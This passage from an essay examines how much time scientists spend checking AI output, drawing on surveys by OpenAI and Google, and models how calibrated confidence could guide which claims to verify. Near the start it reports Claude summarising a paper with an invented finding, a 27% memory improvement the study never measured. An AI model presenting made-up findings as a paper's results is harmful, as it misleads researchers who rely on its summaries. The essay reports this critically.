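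Scientists who decide what to check by how difficult the request is can miss errors, because models can also fail at tasks that look easy. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude to summarise a study of poetry workshops that he had co-written. According to Claude's summary, the paper proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. He and his co-authors had not studied memory, and the paper contained no such figure. Illingworth noticed the error only because he had co-written the paper, and he remarks that a number like 27% makes a sentence feel checked.

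That was one answer from another company's model, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT does this. But reading and learning is the most common use in OpenAI's study, and scientists mostly read papers that other people wrote. Illingworth now asks for the original source every time, which takes him about two minutes. At that rate, checking a literature review with 60 claims would take about two hours.

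### What checking costs

*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), an account of *Nature*'s coverage of the study, reports that about 45% of the scientists surveyed said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited the value of the models. Respondents still thought the models were well worth using. On average, they estimated that they finished research tasks almost twice as fast with AI, and that coding would take nearly three times as long without it.

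These figures warrant caution, partly because the participants had applied for a programme about AI and so were probably keener on it than most scientists. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, one of the outside critics whom 许 quotes, said that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. Liao is a paid contractor at OpenAI, and the other two authors work there. Nobody read the messages, so nobody could confirm by hand that the classifiers had sorted them correctly.

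The most quoted result, that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery, is even weaker evidence of progress. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that respondents were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI, so their answers are forecasts. Liao himself said that an important open question is how many of the models' ideas end up in finished papers. It would be just as useful to know how many of the models' mistakes get into those papers.

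Peer review should catch some of those mistakes, but more than a quarter of the scientists in the study had used AI to assess manuscripts. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, told *Nature* that she found this somewhat worrying, since many journals restrict or forbid it. The models may also miss serious mistakes. Three of them overlooked the flaw in Hsu's paper, and a reviewer who relied on any of those three might have approved the paper.

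A Google study supports the complaint about checking. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research, but they also reported spending substantial time verifying the output. THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) says this checking offsets part of the gain.

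These are also self-reports, and both companies sell the models that the scientists were assessing, so the reported time savings are somewhat suspect. But neither company had much reason to exaggerate how much checking its customers have to do, so that finding is easier to believe.

About 41% of the scientists in Google's survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the delays move to experiments and validation. For example, a laboratory that produces ten hypotheses a month and can test eight adds two a month to its backlog. If a model doubles the number of hypotheses and the laboratory can still test only eight, the backlog grows by 12 a month. Since the laboratory already has more hypotheses than it can test, it would benefit more from knowing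 which to test first than from having more of them.

### Using confidence to decide what to check

Checking a claim saves a scientist time on average if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the time a missed error would waste, is greater than the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and a missed error wastes five hours, or 300 minutes. Any claim with more than a 1 in 30 chance (10/300) of being wrong is then worth checking. For a drug dose, where an error could do far more damage, the threshold would be much lower.

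Now suppose a model makes 100 claims. It gives 60 of them 99% confidence and the other 40 a confidence of 80%, and it is well calibrated. If a check always finds the error and fixing it takes no extra time, the scientist can expect these results:

| What the scientist checks | Time spent checking | Time lost to missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 hours | 43 hours | 43 hours |
| Everything | 16.7 hours | 0 hours | 16.7 hours |
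| Only the 40 less certain claims | 6.7 hours | 3 hours | 9.7 hours |

The scientist saves seven hours by using the model's confidence to decide which claims to check, instead of checking them all. If the model had given all 100 claims its average confidence of 91.4%, it would still have been well calibrated overall. But every claim would have had more than a 1 in 30 chance of being wrong, so the scientist would have had to check them all.

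The time saving disappears if the model is overconfident. If it gives the 60 claims 99% confidence but only 90% of them are right, the scientist misses six errors and loses 30 hours to them. The total is then nearly 37 hours, more than twice as long as checking everything. A scientist who can't tell whether a model is well calibrated therefore has good reason to check everything.

Measuring how often a model's most confident claims are wrong is a lot of work for one person. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 30 are wrong, a scientist would have to check about 90 of them and find no errors (0.967⁹⁰ is just under 5%). The result would apply only to similar questions, and only until the next model replaced that one. OpenAI could do this work once for each model and field and publish the results, so that thousands of scientists wouldn't have to repeat it.

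Nobody seems to have tested whether scientists would save time this way. The OpenAI and Google studies describe how scientists use AI and how much they check its output, but did not vary what the models show them. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), based on 207,000 research sessions with Claude, examines which tasks people use Claude for most and why. The experiments on how readers respond to hedged wording did not involve scientists at work.

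In a direct test, two groups of scientists would check the same answers, but only one group would see a confidence level for each claim. The experimenters would compare how long each group spent checking and how many errors it missed. To know where the errors were, they could use solved but unpublished problems like those in TheoPhysEval. OpenAI should not have trouble finding participants, since it had 20,000 researchers in its programme by November.
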